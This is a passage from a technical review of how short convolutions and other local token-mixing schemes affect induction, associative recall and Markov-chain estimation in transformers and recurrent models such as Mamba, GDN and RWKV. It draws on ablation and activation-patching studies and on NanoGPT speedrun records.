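The constant β depends on how the probabilities were drawn and keeps the estimated probability of a successor that hasn't occurred yet above zero. If all probabilities are equally likely in advance, β is 1. In the sequence 0 1 0 0 1 0, the three earlier 0s were followed by 1, 0 and 1. With β = 1, the estimated probability that a 1 comes next is (2 + 1) / (3 + 2), or 60 per cent.

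This estimate is known as Laplacian smoothing. Where an induction head looks for one successor, the model here has to count all of them.

#### Why counting needs a pair

Bondaschi and colleagues use two short sequences to show what goes wrong if a model sees only one symbol at a time:

0 1 0 1 0 1

0 0 0 1 1 1

Both sequences contain three 0s and three 1s and end in 1. In the first, a 0 followed each earlier 1, so the best estimate of the probability that the next symbol is 1 is 25 per cent. In the second, a 1 followed each earlier 1, so the best estimate is 75 per cent. A recurrent layer that adds up a separate contribution from each symbol ends in the same state for both sequences and makes the same prediction. To tell them apart, it has to add up contributions from pairs of neighbouring symbols.

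A convolution with a kernel size of 2 supplies the pairs. Bondaschi and colleagues prove this for a simplified Mamba layer, which keeps the convolution and the recurrent state but leaves out the gate after the state, the activation functions and the MLP. The layer updates its state H and computes its output y by

H_t = a_t H_{t−1} + x̃_t b_tᵀ

y_t = H_t c_t

As in the full Mamba, b works like a key, x̃ like a value and c like a query. In the construction, a_t is always 1, so the state does not decay. The convolution makes b_t a one-hot code for the previous symbol, while x̃_t and c_t are one-hot codes for the current one.

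Whenever 1 follows 0, the update adds 1 to the entry of H for that pair, so H becomes a table of how often each pair of consecutive symbols has occurred. Multiplying H by c_t selects the counts for the current symbol. The residual connection adds β to each count, and dividing by their sum gives exactly the best possible estimate.

Only the key-like vector b uses the previous symbol. This is the arrangement that worked in the recall experiment, although attention looked up a single value there, while this layer adds up counts.

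Trained models behaved much as the construction predicts. The factor a_t stayed close to 1, and the query for one symbol had almost no overlap with the keys for pairs that began with the other symbol.

#### With and without the convolution

A one-layer model of Mamba-2, a later version of Mamba, came very close to the best possible loss, and the simplified layer did equally well. Without the convolution, the full one-layer model failed, even with its gate and activation functions. Wider vectors didn't help. The loss exceeded the optimum by an average of 0.113 with vectors of 10 numbers, 0.158 with 100 and 0.140 with 1,000. These figures vary by 0.03 to 0.07 between runs, so they show no trend. Adding a second layer did solve the problem.

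Transformers followed the same pattern. An ordinary one-layer transformer failed, and a two-layer one came close to the best estimate, though less closely than Mamba. A one-layer transformer with convolutions on its queries, keys and values succeeded. So in both architectures, adding convolution to one layer had much the same effect as adding another layer. Bondaschi and colleagues didn't test the convolutions on queries, keys and values separately, so this experiment doesn't show which mattered.

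The evidence is less consistent for Mamba than for transformers, because a one-layer Mamba without its convolution still scored 98 per cent on MQAR in Okpekpe and Orvieto's tests.

#### Longer contexts

In a chain of order k, the next symbol depends on the last k symbols. Each count therefore involves k + 1 neighboring symbols, and Bondaschi and colleagues found that Mamba needed a convolution of at least that size. The query-like vector c needs only k positions, because it identifies only the current context. Mamba's usual kernel size of 4 would therefore be enough for chains up to order 3 in a single layer.

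*What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) describes how an ordinary two-layer transformer can handle Markov chains of any order k. One first-layer head attends only to the k previous positions and gives the token i places back a weight proportional to 3^i. For k = 2, the previous token gets a quarter of the weight and the one before it gets three quarters. The weights don't depend on what the tokens are, so a fixed convolution could replace this head exactly, except at the first few positions of the text.

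A convolution doesn't remove the need for memory, however. With two symbols there are 2^k different contexts of length k, and a recurrent model may later need any of them. Bondaschi and colleagues prove that its state, measured in bits, has to grow in proportion to 2^k for its estimates to stay accurate, however many layers it has.

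## Does local mixing make induction form earlier in training?

Local mixing might let a model perform induction with fewer layers, form induction heads after fewer training tokens, or reach a lower final loss. "Learning faster" can mean any of these, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the others. A one-layer model with smeared keys can perform induction where an ordinary one-layer model can't, but a 12-layer model has enough depth either way. Induction heads could also form a billion tokens earlier without affecting the final loss, if the ordinary model catches up. And the loss can fall without any change in induction, because two neighboring tokens usually predict the next one better than a single token does.

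There is good evidence that local mixing lets induction form in fewer layers and lowers loss in small models, but much less evidence about timing. The two-layer model with smeared keys went through the phase change earlier than its control, but this doesn't show that learning a previous-token head was what delayed the change in ordinary models. The delay may have come from another part of the circuit that local mixing also made easier to learn.

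### Supplying parts of the circuit for free

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested this by giving a model finished parts of the induction circuit from the start of training. Their transformers had two attention layers with eight heads each, vectors of 64 numbers and no MLPs. Each training sequence contained two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a picture of one of the two characters again. In the sequence

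A 0 B 1 A

the correct answer is 0. The labels changed at random from one sequence to the next, so the model had to look them up. There were 50 characters and five labels.

Ordinary models first learned to answer with one of the two labels in the sequence, which is right half the time. Their accuracy stayed at that level for a while, then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed in the second layer.

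Singh and colleagues then repeated the training while holding chosen activations at the values a perfect circuit would produce, a method they call clamping. The rest of the model trained normally. They used only one head in the second layer to keep the circuit simple.

| What the model received for free | What it still had to learn | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | A phase change lasting about 200,000 iterations |
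| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | What that head copies, matching, and copying the label | Almost no difference |
| The whole previous-token step | Matching and copying the label | A phase change lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label | The previous-token step and matching | A short plateau, then a phase change lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The previous-token step and copying the label | Matching | A nearly smooth fall in loss |
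| The previous-token step and matching | Copying the label | A smooth fall in loss, with no plateau |

Fixing one or several first-layer heads to attend to the previous token moved the phase change only slightly earlier or later, so learning that attention pattern was not what delayed the circuit. Fixing all eight first-layer heads this way slowed learning severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that some of these heads normally help the second layer copy the label, but they did not investigate further. Built-in mixing avoids this problem because it leaves the attention heads free for other functions.

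When Singh and colleagues supplied the whole previous-token step, the model's phase change took a little over a third as long as the ordinary model's. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, they computed the second layer's attention as if its input were A A 0 B A, but took the values from the original sequence. The label 0 then had the key of A, and the label 1 had the key of B. This is the ideal setting of KV shifting, except that the last position kept its own key. The clamped model was therefore very close to a one-layer model with perfectly shifted keys.

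The clamping experiment is the closest available test of how local mixing could affect when induction forms, but it probably overstates the benefit. The clamp kept the current and previous tokens in separate vectors, whereas a smeared key adds them together, so the model has to separate them. The figures also measure how long the phase change lasted, not when it began.

Supplying the copying step shortened the phase change even more, but the two results don't show which step is harder to learn. The clamp that supplied copying also ruled out the three labels that weren't in the sequence, so the model began at the stage that an ordinary model reaches only after some training.

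### Why removing one obstacle leaves a delay

Singh and colleagues explain the phase change with a simple model in which several parts multiply one another. Suppose that a model's output is the product abc of three numbers, the correct output is 1, and training reduces half the squared error. Each update then changes a in proportion to

(1 − abc) × bc

If all three numbers start at 0.1, this comes to about 0.01. If b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, so a changes 90 times as fast. Each number changes slowly while the others are small, even though none of them is difficult to learn.

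With very small updates, the output takes 9.1 units of time to reach one half when all three numbers start at 0.1. Fixing one of them at 1 reduces this to 2.3 units, and fixing two reduces it to 0.6. The output barely moves at first and then rises quickly if at least two numbers can change, but it approaches 1 smoothly from the start if only one can. The clamped transformers followed the same pattern, with the previous-token step, matching and copying as the three factors.

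On this account, a built-in previous-token step speeds up the learning of matching and copying, which can still hold each other back. How much time it saves depends on how hard those two parts are to learn. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of characters, matching took longer to learn, and when they added labels, copying did. Both changes still delayed induction in models that were given the previous-token step. A language model has to match and copy tens of thousands of different tokens, so these two parts may cause a larger share of the delay than they did with 50 characters and five labels. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary may postpone induction heads.

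The second layer also has to learn where to find the previous token in the vectors it receives. Singh and colleagues froze the first layers of fully trained models and trained a new second layer on top of each. The second layer learned much faster when both layers had started from the same random weights than when they had started from different ones. All the frozen layers already performed the previous-token step, but they wrote the result in different directions. Local mixing puts the previous token's information in place from the start of training, but later matrices still have to learn to read it.

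### Canon layers and chains of lookups

The learning curves for Canon layers seem to conflict with the clamping results. Allen-Zhu measured the curves on the chain-following task, in which a model reads a list of links, such as a → b and b → c, and must name the item a given number of links, or hops, away without writing out the items in between. A one-hop question is ordinary associative recall, and each further hop requires another lookup.

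In the harder version of the task, questions had up to 16 hops. Allen-Zhu trained eight-layer transformers with and without Canon layers and tracked their accuracy separately on questions of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hops. In some comparisons, both models learned one-hop questions at almost the same pace, but the model with Canon layers learned all the multi-hop questions much faster.

Taken alone, the one-hop curves suggest that Canon layers didn't make induction form any earlier. Allen-Zhu attributes this to the model's eight layers, which make one-hop retrieval easy with or without local mixing. Singh and colleagues used small models with only two layers and left a single head in the second. An eight-layer model has many more heads that could happen to start close to a working circuit. In the clamping study, the model also learned sooner with all eight second-layer heads available than with only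 one.

The task may have hidden a benefit of local mixing. Each item's name was five to seven tokens long, drawn from a vocabulary of four, so the preceding token gives very little information about which item came before. An induction head has to match most of a name, and a single convolution over four positions doesn't cover a full name. The curves also plot accuracy, not attention, so induction heads could have formed at different times in the two models without a visible effect on the curves.

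Canon layers did help with shallow questions on another task, in which the model had to list everything that a given item depends on. With 110 items, an eight-layer model with vectors of 768 numbers reached the following accuracies after equal training:

| Depth of the dependencies | Without Canon layers | With Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 62% |
| 2 | 12% | 50% |
| 3 | 7% | 41% |
| 4 | 4% | 36% |
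| 5 | 3% | 35% |

Accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points at every depth, and the deepest questions gained the most in relative terms.

Some of the faster learning is unrelated to induction. When each invented biography appeared only 100 times in training, models with gated MLPs could store 10 to 15 per cent more information if they had Canon layers. A model recalls these facts from its weights, so it doesn't need to search the context for them.

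### Why longer chains might benefit more

Allen-Zhu argues that needing fewer layers can't explain the gain on long chains. Canon layers remove the need for one attention layer in the first lookup, and later lookups can use the same keys, so the model needs only about one fewer layer in total. Yet models with Canon layers handled two to four times as many hops.

The proposed explanation starts with models learning in stages, first one-hop questions, then two-hop questions, and so on. If you freeze a model that has mastered three hops and train new layers on top to answer four-hop questions, training fails completely, according to Allen-Zhu, even though the larger model has enough layers for the task. The frozen layers keep only what three-hop questions require, and may have discarded details that a fourth hop needs, such as which item the question named. Training therefore has to use the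 errors on four-hop questions to correct the earlier layers too. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li called this backward feature correction in earlier theoretical work on networks that do not process sequences.

In a language model, some of the missing details belong at earlier tokens, so corrections have to travel back through the text as well as down through the layers. Ordinary residual connections carry them only between layers at the same token. Attention can carry them to other tokens, but an untrained head that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens passes only about a thousandth of the signal to each. A Canon layer gives corrections a direct route in every block from the first step of training. Its output at position t includes w_1 ⊙ h_{t−1}, so any error at position t also produces a correction at position t − 1, scaled by w_1.

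The experiments support parts of this account. Questions with longer chains improved more than one-hop questions did, and Canon layers in the first block alone gave only a small part of the improvement, so the benefit isn't limited to combining neighboring tokens once at the start. The route for corrections follows from the formula, but the claim that it causes the faster learning is an inference. Allen-Zhu compares Canon layers to "residual links" in time only as an analogy.

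A simpler explanation also fits both results. Each lookup produces new information, and later blocks may need to combine it across neighboring tokens again, especially when every name is several tokens long. Canon layers in every block would then help by passing information forward, however corrections travel back. Allen-Zhu makes a similar point about models without position encoding, which have to locate nearby tokens again in every layer and gained least from Canon layers in the first block alone. Researchers could test this by leaving each Canon layer's output unchanged but blocking the corrections it sends to earlier tokens. If long chains still improved as much, the backward route would not be the cause.

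Whichever explanation is right, the gain is faster learning, and Allen-Zhu expects that an ordinary transformer could eventually answer 16-hop questions about as well.

### Measured gains in a training contest

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 processors, to a loss of 3.28 on web text that the model hasn't seen. It began with a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. According to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. METR cautions that the records include only the ideas that worked, and that some of those ideas may not help larger models.

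The contest measures how long a model takes to reach a given loss, so it doesn't directly test whether induction forms earlier. A change can set a record by reducing either the number of training steps or the time per step.

#### Smeared embeddings

In September 2025, a contributor mixed neighboring tokens before the first layer:

x'_t = x_t + λ g_t x_{t−1}

Here x_t is the token's initial vector, λ is a learned number and g_t is a gate between 0 and 1, computed from the first 12 entries of x_t. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* explains that several heads in a transformer often turn into previous-token heads, which is an inefficient use of attention. The table of records in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's code repository, shows that the record time fell from 2.565 to 2.547 minutes, a gain of about 1.1 seconds, or 0.7 per cent.

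On average, the model gave the previous token a weight of only 0.07. In a smeared key, this would be s = 0.93, but a simple induction head prefers B to A only when s is below 0.5. Some tokens may get larger weights than the average, but the gain probably doesn't come from induction in the first layer. Later layers could still amplify the trace of the previous token or use it to predict common phrases.

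#### Shifted keys

Another record, from December 2025, used shifted keys specifically to make induction possible in one layer. In *New WR 128.8s*, ClassicLarry (2025) replaced the contents of the half of each head's key channels that have no rotary position encoding with those of the previous token's key, and left the other half unchanged. A query can therefore use the shifted channels to find what followed an earlier copy of the current token, or the unshifted ones to find a token by its own identity. The two tokens' keys stay in separate channels, whereas a smeared key mixes them. Another contributor pointed out that Bo Peng, who later created RWKV, had used a similar shift on half of the channels in a GPT model in 2020.

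The average time fell from 131.2 to 128.9 seconds, and training took 50 fewer steps. ClassicLarry attributes most of the gain to the shifted keys, which made it possible to drop these steps. But the record combined the shift with several smaller changes, so the saving of about 2.4 seconds doesn't measure the effect of the shift alone. Shifting half of the channels worked better than shifting all of them or shifting only some of the heads. Shifting the keys in every layer gave the lowest loss but took more time, so the record used the shift only in the layers that can attend furthest back.

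#### Embeddings for pairs of tokens

*New Record* (ClassicLarry, 2026) reports a larger gain from a design that doesn't mix vectors. It gives the model a table of about 250,000 extra vectors and uses a formula to assign each pair of consecutive tokens to one of them. Every layer adds the vector for the current pair to the residual stream. The record run took 1,600 training steps instead of 1,765 and was 5.6 seconds faster. ClassicLarry attributes 5.1 of those seconds to the pair vectors.

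The model already had smeared embeddings and shifted keys, so explicit information about the previous token was still useful on top of both. But the loss can improve this way without better induction. The vector for a pair such as "New York" can encode which words usually come next, without any search of the context. It helps less with pairs that were rare or absent in training, where induction is most useful.

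One contributor reported that, with the pair vectors in place, training was faster without the smeared embeddings, but withdrew the claim after more runs showed no improvement. ClassicLarry had already tried removing the smeared embeddings and found that the loss suddenly jumped in one run out of five. When gains are only a second or two, a single lucky run can be misleading.

#### When induction forms in these models

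By October 2025, the fastest run used only 0.73 billion training tokens, fewer than the roughly 1 to 3 billion at which induction heads formed in the small models of Olsson and colleagues. Yet the contest models can apparently perform induction. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a long, unusual web address that the model predicted perfectly the second time it appeared.

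Induction therefore seems to form much earlier in these models, but local mixing is only one of dozens of changes that could be responsible. The contest models also use a different optimizer, different attention windows and many extra connections between layers. The two-layer comparison with smeared keys, though much older, is better evidence on timing because its models differed only in their keys.

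## What does the short convolution do inside trained recurrent models?

Mamba and many other recurrent language models have no attention heads, so they can't learn a previous-token head. Most of them have a short convolution instead. Researchers have tested whether it does the same job by removing it from models and measuring recall, and by replacing activations inside trained models to see where information about a key goes. Most of these studies found that recall in Mamba depends on the convolution, but in one, Mamba did almost as well without it.

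### Locating the step that binds a key to its value

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, traced associative recall through two-layer models of several designs. (The first author is Aryaman Arora, not the Simran Arora of *Zoology*.) Each sequence had 32 key-value pairs, from a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and a single query at the end. A shorter example is

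A 2 C 3 F 9 … C → ?

where the answer is 3. They first ran the model on the intact sequence and saved its activations. Then they replaced the C in the list with another token, so that nothing in the text connected C with 3. Finally, they ran this corrupted sequence again, but put back the saved vector at one position, between the first layer and the second. The position at which this brings back the answer shows how far the first layer had got:

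- At the 3, the first layer had already copied C to its value, as in induction.
- At the final C, the first layer had already found the answer.
- At the earlier C, the first layer had done neither, and the second layer does all the work.

The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for models with vectors of 256 numbers:

| Model | Intact | Key corrupted | Restored at earlier key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
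|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Attention and Based, a model that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, both used the two-step circuit that Olsson and colleagues had described. In Based, the first layer's convolution replaced the previous-token head, and the second layer did the lookup. In Mamba, Hyena and DeltaNet (a recurrent model related to GDN), the first layer retrieved the answer by itself.

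Other tests confirmed that Mamba needs only one layer for this. A one-layer Mamba answered 96 per cent of the queries correctly, slightly more than the 91 per cent for a two-layer Mamba. One-layer attention failed. In three-layer Mamba models, the retrieval usually happened in the first layer and sometimes in the last.

Mamba's scores may understate what it can do, because Arora, Rathi and colleagues mistakenly gave every model absolute position embeddings. They intended these only for attention, and the recurrent models generally did better without them.

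### Inside Mamba's first layer

Restoring vectors between layers can't show how a single layer retrieves an answer, so Arora, Rathi and colleagues varied the size of Mamba's convolution, which normally covers four positions. The models learned the task with sizes of 2 and above, which include the previous token, but failed almost completely with size 1 or no convolution.

They then repeated the restoration test on the output of the convolution. If the convolution worked like a previous-token head, information about C would appear at the 3. Only one of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any useful degree did this, in its second layer. In the other nine, the first layer's convolution moved the information about C two positions forward, to F, the next key in the list.

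With a kernel of size 4, the vector at F can contain C, 3 and F at once, so the recurrent layer can store 3 under C while it processes F. The layer needs the key and its value to be in the same vector, which can happen at the value's own position or at a later one. A kernel of size 2 can't reach from C to F, so the models with that kernel probably bind the pair at the value. Arora, Rathi and colleagues count both cases as induction, because in each of them one component associates the key with the value and another retrieves the value later.

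However, a convolution isn't sufficient for recall. Hyena has one too, but it reached only 30 per cent. H3 has a shift designed specifically for recall, but it never exceeded 2 per cent on this test, although it solved the easier test in its original paper almost perfectly. Recall also fell to almost zero when Arora, Rathi and colleagues replaced the short convolutions in Based with long ones that span the whole text.

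### When key and value are not neighbors

In associative recall, the value always comes right after its key, which is ideal for a convolution. Ordinary language is less regular. To know who ate the chicken in "John had some chicken and Mary decided to have pork", a model has to connect words that can be any distance apart.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues designed a second task, Associative Treecall (ATR), to test this. An artificial grammar generates each sequence by expanding symbols into groups of up to five. The last symbol in a group is the "parent" of the others. Any of the others can expand into a whole phrase, so the distance between a symbol and its parent varies. After reading the sequence, the model is given one of the symbols again and has to output its parent.

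Mamba matched or beat every other design on this task at every width. With its convolution, it again retrieved the answer in a single layer. Without the convolution, it still scored 93.4 per cent at a width of 256, compared with 92.2 per cent for the intact Based model, but it used a different method. Restoring the vector at the parent's position now brought back most of the lost performance, so the first layer was storing the key at the value's position and the second was looking it up, as in a transformer. With no convolution, only the recurrent state can carry information between positions, so the first layer's recurrence was doing what a previous-token head does, but over variable distances.

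The 93.4 per cent is less impressive than the same score on associative recall would be. The vocabulary has only 20 symbols, and the grammar makes some parents much more likely than others, so a model can often guess correctly. One-layer attention, which can't perform induction efficiently, still scored 75 per cent. When Arora, Rathi and colleagues kept a fifth of the possible question-answer pairs out of training, all the intact models did much worse on those pairs. At a width of 256, attention fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Part of the intact models' scores therefore comes from memorized pairs, and the same may be true of the convolution-free Mamba's score.

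It is also unclear why the same two-layer Mamba didn't use its recurrent state in this way for ordinary recall, where it failed without a convolution. One possible reason is vocabulary size, since passing on one of 20 symbols is much easier than passing on one of thousands. Another is that a model can partly succeed on ATR by guessing well from the start, which gives it an early training signal. In ordinary recall, all pairings are equally likely, so a model gains little until it can bind keys to values.

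### Taking a one-layer Mamba apart

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, removed one component after another from a one-layer Mamba and trained each version on MQAR. The sequences had 16 pairs and a vocabulary of 128 tokens, and the models had vectors of 64 numbers. The accuracies are averages over five runs:

| Version, with each change added to the ones above | Accuracy |
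|---|---|
| Mamba without layer normalization | 1.00 |
| No decay of the state | 1.00 |
| No gate | 1.00 |
| No activation function after the convolution | 1.00 |
| Convolution reduced from four positions to two | 1.00 |
| Convolution reduced to one position | 0.06 |

The last score is what a model gets by guessing among the 16 values in the text. The model retains which values occurred, but not which key each belongs to.

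However, more training couldn't have improved the last version. With neither decay nor convolution, its state is a sum of contributions from single tokens, so the lists A 4 B 3 and A 3 B 4 produce the same state. The experiment shows that the convolution is necessary for recall when nothing else in the model is sensitive to order, but it can't show whether a complete Mamba, which has a decay, also needs the convolution.

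The simplified model is small enough that its mechanism can be checked directly. Koren and colleagues describe a circuit in which the input matrix makes two copies of each token, and the convolution leaves one in place and shifts the other by one position. The state then stores each token with the preceding token as its key, and a later query retrieves it. Bondaschi and colleagues used the same arrangement to count pairs.

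Koren and colleagues tested for such a circuit by multiplying the matrices together along each path through a trained model. Individual weights are a poor test because a model can rotate its vectors in one matrix and undo the rotation in the next, but multiplying the matrices cancels these rotations. As predicted, only two paths had weights clearly different from zero. One compared the current query with the token *before* each stored value, and the other copied the stored value to the output.

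Once the convolution has bound the pairs, the size of the state limits how many the model can recall. Let D be the width of the vectors, N the number of state entries per channel, F the number of pairs and V the size of the vocabulary. For MQAR, Koren and colleagues derive an approximate recall probability of

Φ(√(ND / (1.25F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. For 16 pairs, a vocabulary of 1,024 and vectors of 64 numbers, the formula predicts 71 per cent with N = 8 and 95 per cent with N = 16. Accuracies of trained models followed the predicted curve closely, although Koren and colleagues used the best of several runs for each size. The complete Mamba followed a curve of the same shape and did somewhat better.

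The convolution also can't help a model update what it has stored. When each key appeared several times with different values and the model had to give the latest, a simplified one-layer model did no better than choosing among the stored values at random. It had stored each new value in the same place as the old ones. Two-layer models could correct this, because the first layer can read out the old value and the second can then store the difference between the old and new values.

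### Varying the convolution and the recurrence separately

Mamba, RWKV-7 and GDN differ in how they update their state as well as in how they mix neighboring tokens. A comparison between the complete models can't tell which difference matters. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, combined several recurrences with and without the same convolution. All the models had one layer, vectors of 32 numbers, about 29,000 parameters and a state of 1,024 numbers. The convolution covered four positions and added about 500 parameters. With 32 pairs to recall, the average accuracies were:

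| Recurrence | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 | 65.3% | 99.2% |
| GDN | 51.8% | 98.3% |
| RWKV-7 without its removal of old values | 39.0% | 95.8% |
| Mamba-2 | 15.1% | 59.2% |

Each figure is an average of at least ten runs. Choosing at random among the values in the text would give about 7 per cent.

The convolution mattered more than the choice of recurrence. Removing the old value stored under a key, the main refinement in RWKV-7 and GDN, raised accuracy by 26 percentage points in RWKV-7 models without a convolution, but by only 3 points in those with one. Much of the apparent gain from better state updates may therefore come from compensating for missing local mixing.

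Boesch and Wee also checked that the models were binding keys to values. They swapped the values between keys in test sequences and counted how often a model still gave the original answer. GDN with a convolution did so in 3.7 per cent of cases, which is about chance, so it was following the new pairings.

Boesch and Wee use RWKV-7's recurrence and don't list token shift among its components. The 34-point gain from the convolution suggests that this recurrence also depends on some kind of local mixing. A complete RWKV-7 already gets information about the previous token from token shift, so a convolution may not help it as much.

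The task may also exaggerate the effect. In ordinary MQAR, the model answers at the position of the repeated key. Here it answers at a blank position right after that key, so it needs information about the previous token both to store the pairs and to look one up, and the convolution helps with both.

The learning rate also made a large difference. The models in the table all used the same rate. At its best rate, GDN without a convolution reached 87.0 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for GDN with one, so the gap shrank from 47 points to 13. Mamba-2 without a convolution reached only 17.2 per cent at its best rate. Boesch and Wee give no tuned result for RWKV-7 without a convolution, and its gap might shrink too.

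The version of Mamba-2 in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* is also weaker than the original. The official implementation, which has the convolution, scored 86.7 per cent at the shared learning rate and 95.5 per cent at its best one. The paper is a preliminary report that has not been peer reviewed, and its models are tiny.

The convolution helps with more than recall. Boesch and Wee also gave GDN a series of rearrangements of five objects and asked for the combined result. After four rearrangements, the model with a convolution was right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the model without one.

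### Why did Mamba score 98 per cent without its convolution?

Okpekpe and Orvieto found that their one-layer transformer needed a convolution to solve MQAR, but a one-layer Mamba did not. Mamba scored 99 per cent with its convolution and 98 per cent without it. A version with only the selective state-space model and an MLP, without the convolution or the gate, also scored 98 per cent, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the result. They concluded that Mamba's ability comes from the state-space model itself.

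This seems to contradict the other studies, but their models and tasks differed in several ways:

| Study | Layers | Width | Pairs | Does the state decay? | Mamba without convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora, Rathi and colleagues | 2 | 16 to 256 | 32 | Yes | Near zero |
| Koren and colleagues | 1 | 64 | 16 | No | 6% |
| Boesch and Wee (Mamba-2) | 1 | 32 | 32 | Yes | 15%, or 17% when tuned |
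| Okpekpe and Orvieto | 1 | 64 to 2,048 | 4 to 64 | Yes | 98% |

#### Decay as a source of order

Koren and colleagues' result doesn't conflict with the 98 per cent, because their model had lost every other way to register the order of tokens. A complete Mamba multiplies its existing state by factors that depend on each new token. After A 4, the contribution of A has been scaled by the factors for 4, and after A 3, by those for 3. The lists A 4 B 3 and A 3 B 4 therefore leave different states, and a model could in principle use the difference to tell which value followed A.

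Reading the answer out of such a state would be hard, since every later token rescales it again. An MLP after the recurrent layer might help. Okpekpe and Orvieto's models had one, unlike the Mamba models of Arora, Rathi and colleagues. Nobody has traced how the convolution-free model that scored 98 per cent finds its answers, so this is only a possible mechanism.

#### Width and depth

Depth can't explain the conflict. The Mamba models of Arora, Rathi and colleagues had an extra layer and still failed.

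The small width of their models probably explains the low score that Boesch and Wee report. They used vectors of 32 numbers because the designs were hard to compare in larger models. At a width of 128, every design solved every version of their task. Okpekpe and Orvieto used widths from 64 to 2,048 but don't state which one they used for the ablation.

The number of pairs isn't reported either, but ordinary attention scored 2 per cent, which suggests that its answers were random picks from 64 values. If so, the ablation used the hardest version of the task, and Mamba probably didn't succeed because the test was easy.

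Width is a weaker explanation for the failure that Arora, Rathi and colleagues observed, because they tried widths of up to 256 with half as many pairs and the same vocabulary size.

#### Learning rates and the amount of practice

Okpekpe and Orvieto tuned the learning rate more finely than earlier studies. Arora, Rathi and colleagues tried rates that differed by a factor of up to 1,000, but could still have missed the narrow range in which Mamba learns recall. Tuning is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In Boesch and Wee's experiments, it closed most of the gap for GDN but hardly helped Mamba-2, though they tested only three rates.

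The studies also differ greatly in how much training the models received. Arora, Rathi and colleagues made 16 passes over about 100,000 sequences with one query in each, so a model received feedback on about 1.6 million answers. Okpekpe and Orvieto made 50 passes over the same number of sequences, with a query for each pair. This gives 20 million answers with four pairs per sequence and 320 million with 64, or 12 to 200 times as many. A model that has to extract token order from its decay may need this much training, while a convolution provides the order from the start.

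These differences make the two results compatible, but no experiment has varied them one at a time. The practice, the MLP, the learning rate and the mistaken position embeddings all favored Okpekpe and Orvieto's convolution-free Mamba. Other evidence suggests that a decay is a poor substitute for a convolution. In experiments by Bondaschi and colleagues, a one-layer Mamba-2 with a decay but no convolution couldn't learn to count pairs of symbols.

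Most likely, Mamba can learn recall without a convolution under favorable conditions but learns it much more easily with one. The restoration tests show that Mamba uses the convolution when it is present. The 98 per cent result shows that another solution exists, not that an intact Mamba relies on it.

### Recall among distractors

A convolution helps a model store pairs, but in a long text the model also has to select the pairs worth storing. Boesch and Wee tested this by giving two-layer models four pairs, then a stretch of irrelevant tokens, and finally a query. GDN with a convolution scored about 2 per cent, no better than chance, although it had recalled almost all of 32 pairs when there were no irrelevant tokens in between. Mamba-2 with a convolution and RWKV-7 without one also scored about 2 per cent. The attention model answered every query correctly.

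Accuracy was just as low with 64 tokens as with 256, so the models weren't gradually forgetting the pairs. Boesch and Wee suspected that training gave them too little feedback to learn what to ignore. GDN with a convolution learned the task in seven of ten runs when they varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, but in only one of ten when the distance was fixed, even though it then received feedback on more answers per sequence.

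The convolution was still necessary in a harder version, where the irrelevant tokens included the same keys with different values and the model had to give the first value. With a training schedule that gradually increased the distance, GDN succeeded in nine of ten runs with a convolution and in none of ten without it. So in these small models, neither the convolution nor the schedule was enough alone.

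### Evidence from pretrained models

All these results come from small models that learned a single artificial task. A convolution has many other uses in models trained on ordinary text, and there is much less evidence about what it does there.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) examines how a pretrained model keeps track of names. Each prompt introduces three people and then describes two of them giving something to the third, whom the model has to name. For each position in the text, the study estimates how much each connection between two layers contributes to the answer.

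Layer 39 was the hub. Almost every earlier layer connected to it at every name. It also had important connections at words right after names. At "gave", which follows the last name, layer 39 connected to seven of the eight layers after it. At two occurrences of "and", each right after a name, it received extra connections from earlier layers.

This is the pattern you would expect if something moved each name one position forward, and the convolution in layer 39 could do that. But these connections link whole layers, and each layer contains both a convolution and a recurrent state, so the connections alone can't show which one moved the name. A shift of one position also wouldn't establish induction, because the task is to identify who is missing from a list, not to repeat what followed a name earlier.

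Koren and colleagues tested recall in pretrained Mamba-2 models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Each prompt listed random eight-letter keys with five-digit values and ended with one of the keys. As in the small models, accuracy fell as the number of pairs grew, and the largest model did best. The researchers left the convolutions intact, so the test doesn't measure how much the models depend on them. Random keys and values usually take several tokens each, so a single convolution over four positions often can't cover a whole pair. To link a key to its value, a pretrained model probably has to combine convolutions from several layers or use its recurrent state as well.

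## Does local mixing still help in large models, and can it replace other machinery?

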